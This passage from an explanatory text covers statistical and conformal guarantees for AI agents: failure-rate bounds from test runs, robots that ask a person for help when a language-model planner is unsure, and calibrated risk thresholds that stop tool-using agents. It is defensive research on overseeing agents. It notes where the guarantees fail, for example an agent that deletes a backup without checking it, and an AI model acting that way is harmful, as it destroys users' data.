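So 300 runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. The 604 error-free SysML translations support a failure rate below about 0.5% for the mixture of models and prompts in that study.

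The confidence level applies to one test of one fixed agent. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and releases one that passes all 300 test runs. Each version passes with probability 0.049, so the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

The runs must also be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are not 300 independent runs if the agent tends to fail a given task every time. In the worst case they count as only 30, and the limit is then about 10% of tasks.

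Most importantly, the limit applies only to the distribution the runs came from. Suppose the new backup is damaged on one test server in 1,000. An agent that always deletes without checking would pass all 300 runs with probability 0.74. On servers where 10% of new backups are damaged, the same agent would lose data 10% of the time.

Sampling can establish a lower failure rate with the same number of runs if a proof already covers some of the cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), the source of the three billion figure, combines proof and sampling in this way. If a proof covers 99% of the cases and 300 runs drawn from the remaining 1% produce no failures, the overall failure rate is below 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000.

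### Asking for help when the model is unsure

*Conformal prediction* uses samples to decide when an agent may act alone. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that use a language model as a planner. The model writes four possible next steps, the scaffold adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

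The threshold comes from a calibration set of situations in which people have marked the correct option. Each situation's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. With 19 situations and a target of 90%, the threshold depends on the 18th-lowest score. A new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so its score is no higher than the 18th-lowest score with probability 18/20. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2, and the correct option is among them at least 90% of the time.

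Suppose a model on the server gives deletion a probability of 0.7, the check 0.25 and stopping 0.05. Two options pass the threshold, so the agent asks. If the model gave deletion 0.95, the agent would delete without asking, even if that were a mistake. The guarantee limits only the average rate of such errors over a long series of situations, so it doesn't rule out an error on this particular server.

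A guarantee for each step doesn't extend to a whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that this is because later states depend on the agent's earlier decisions, and success may depend on the whole sequence. Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration sequence by the step where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. A threshold calculated from these scores keeps the entire correct sequence available with the target probability.

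In a test, a real robot that sorted toy food completed 74% of its tasks, against a target of 75%. It completed 38% when it never asked for help. But to reach 74%, it needed help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. The guarantee therefore covers the robot and the person together. It assumes that the person answers correctly, the prompt describes the scene accurately and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

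A useless model can satisfy the guarantee by always asking for help. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports this for a small Gemma 3 model in a grid world. To reach the 95% target, the model kept all six possible actions and asked for help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced requests for help to 12.7% of steps, and training that also penalised unnecessary options reduced them to 9.7%. The fine-tuned model still met the target in a new setting with different objects. The theorem does not guarantee this, and the new grid was smaller, which may have made the tasks easier.

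### Newer methods for tool-using agents

Other recent methods use calibration to decide whether to trust an action or a run. *CORA* (2026) estimates the harm of each action a phone agent proposes and sets a threshold that limits how often the agent takes harmful actions. It met its target on test data not used for calibration.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat a whole run as one case. They give each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores as

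risk of the run = 1 − the product of (1 − risk of the step) over all steps

Ten steps with a risk of 0.05 each give a total risk of 0.40. The scaffold accepts a run if its total risk is below a threshold and otherwise intervenes, for example by calling a person. With 199 calibration runs and a limit of 5%, it chooses the highest threshold at which at most nine of the accepted runs fail. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the calibration runs and the new run must be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information.

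The 5% limits the chance that a run is both accepted and a failure. If the scaffold accepts only one run in ten, half of the accepted runs could be failures without exceeding the limit. Rejecting a run after it finishes doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the backup, so Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run early. They acknowledge that exchangeability is often too strong an assumption, because tools, documents and users change. Their extension for such changes gives more weight to similar past runs, but requires another assumption about how quickly the risk can change.

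A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate where mistakes matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) considers the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and the text of an email. If destination fields, such as the recipient, make up 12% of all fields, a 1% limit on the overall error rate allows errors in about 8% of destination fields. For an agent that pays invoices, the errors could all be in the account number.

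| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each plan | Every accepted plan is valid according to the checker's model | The checker is sound and its model is right | Finding a plan at all, and effects the model leaves out |
| Having the language model write a problem for a planner | The plan reaches the written goal | The written goal, initial state and actions match the real ones | A valid plan for the wrong problem |
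| Verifying the policy | The probability of a stated event, up to a small numerical error | A known environment, a visible state and a fixed policy | Other prompts, seeds and model versions, and tasks with too many states |
| Statistical bounds and conformal prediction | A limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence or on average | Test cases from the same distribution as real use, and correct human help if the agent asks for it | Changed conditions, rare disasters and any particular case |
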